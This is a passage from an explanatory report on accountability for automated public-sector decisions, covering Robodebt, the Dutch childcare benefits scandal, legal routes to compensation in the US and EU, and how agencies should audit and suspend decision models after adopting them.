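The judge also said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. More evidence emerged at the royal commission, and in 2024 two claimants sought to reopen the settlement. The court approved a new settlement in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at A$475 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) allowed up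 to A$50,000 for a physical or psychiatric injury, and relatives could also claim if a debt had contributed to a death that made them ill. The government again admitted no liability. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Individuals have faced much milder consequences. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who still worked in the public service, one of whom retired before being penalised. It could not punish those who had left, including Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, two former heads of the department that ran the scheme, who were responsible for 25 of the breaches. Campbell had failed to ensure that the department sought legal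 advice in 2017, and Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman.

The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either for prosecution, because the admissions they made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial and there was too little other evidence.

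The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been the minister in charge of the proposal. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Campbell had still breached the code 12 times, which shows that someone cleared of corruption may not have done the job properly.

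The Robodebt investigations were unusual in concentrating on senior people. The Australian Public Service Commission noted that front-line and junior staff had properly raised concerns and that their superiors had not listened. It also said that "but I wasn't told" is not a good enough excuse for leaders, who remain accountable for the work they delegate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

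In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model trained on past claims to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, starting in 2013. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reports that the staff received no explanation of why the model had selected a family. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

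The model was only part of the problem, because investigators also pursued whole groups of parents when they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. Once a family was under suspicion, the authority could reclaim an entire year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority also labelled many of them as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, so they could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

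Some of the nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents lost their homes. For years the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule, so even parents who appealed often had little protection. The court reversed its position in 2019 and later acknowledged that it had taken too long to do so.

The junior minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019, and the whole government resigned in January 2021. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. The data protection authority ruled that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021, so one public body paid another. Prosecutors decided not to bring charges, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for much of its official work. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000,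 but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

In both countries, officials treated the system's output as established fact and left the recipient to disprove it. A more accurate model would have put fewer Dutch families under suspicion, but it would not have changed a rule that required families to repay a year's benefit over a missing signature.

### Legal routes to compensation

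In the United States, people who sue police officers and other local officials usually claim that the officials violated their constitutional rights. The main obstacle is qualified immunity. The Supreme Court said in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) that it protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". Courts have decided few cases about predictive tools, so officials can often argue that the law was unclear. The judge in *Osorio v. Kilmer* has so far rejected that defence. Judges have almost complete immunity for their rulings, so a defendant whom a judge wrongly jails because of a risk score can appeal but cannot sue the judge for damages.

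A city has no qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) the victim must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely that the city employs the person who did wrong. In *Killinger v. Reno*, for example, the officer has immunity for the arrest itself, so much depends on the claim that the city failed to train him. A victim can recover nothing if the law was too unclear for the officer to be liable and no city policy or custom caused the violation.

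Doctors are liable for negligence if they give worse care than a reasonable doctor would have given and this harms the patient. Neither following a model nor rejecting one determines by itself whether a doctor was negligent. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, 2019) argues that this test makes standard treatment the safest choice legally. A doctor who gives the normal dose of a drug when a model correctly recommends an unusually high one is probably not liable, even if the patient gets worse as a result.

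Juries may judge such cases differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge them. Doctors who accepted a model's advice to give standard care seemed more reasonable than those who rejected it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect doctors in the same way. The standard will also change as doctors start to rely on these tools, and ignoring a well-tested alert without examining the patient could become negligent. A hospital may be liable for its doctors' mistakes and for its own, such as installing a model without testing it.

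Victims can also sue the developer. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

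The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. The family of a patient who died after a faulty sepsis model failed to produce an alert might have a claim, but Ana could not use the directive to recover her lost benefit. A single wrong prediction does not make a product defective. If the developer of a sepsis model says clearly that it misses 40% of cases, a hospital cannot reasonably expect it to catch every case.

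### What an agency owes after adoption

Lawsuits usually come years after the harm, so the agency needs to look for problems itself. Spatola warns that human review can become "procedural theater", a step in the process that is too cursory to catch errors, and recommends monitoring for over-reliance on a tool once it is in use. Someone outside the team that chose the model should do the monitoring, since that team has a reason to defend its choice.

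The audit should cover both the model's accuracy and what happened to people. For a fraud model, that includes how many flags were correct, how many people wrongly lost money, how long corrections took, and whether the results differ between groups. Auditors should use the case logs described earlier to measure how often staff follow right and wrong advice, and repeat the analysis whenever the workload or software changes.

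The audit should also cover complaints and appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative tribunal, ruled in several cases that Robodebt's income averaging had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, the rulings stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials tell the department's head about important tribunal decisions, and that managers review and respond to feedback from front-line staff.

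The agency should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model. Suppose it adopts a fraud model because 60% of flags are correct, and promises to suspend it if fewer than half are correct in a monthly random check of 100 flags. If 60% of all flags are still correct, the agency will suspend the model by chance in only about 2% of months. If the true figure has fallen to 40%, it will suspend the model about 97% of the time. If it checked only 20 flags a month, it would suspend a model that was still 60% correct in about one month in eight, and miss the fall to 40% about a quarter of the time.

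A named person must have the power to suspend the model without approval from the vendor or a minister. The agency also needs a way to keep working without the model, or managers will feel unable to switch it off. Whoever reviews the model must be free to question its whole basis. During Robodebt's pause in 2017, officials worked on problems with how recipients experienced the system, but they kept the income averaging on which it was based.

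Outside auditors can help, because an agency may not want to find its own mistakes. The royal commission recommended that Australia consider creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Progress has been slow. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes a private member's bill that would require transparency, human oversight and a right to review.

When an audit finds an error, the agency should fix the model and review earlier decisions. If a faulty address match affected Ana, it probably affected other claimants, some of whom may have paid without complaint. The agency has their records, so it can find and repay them without waiting for them to ask.
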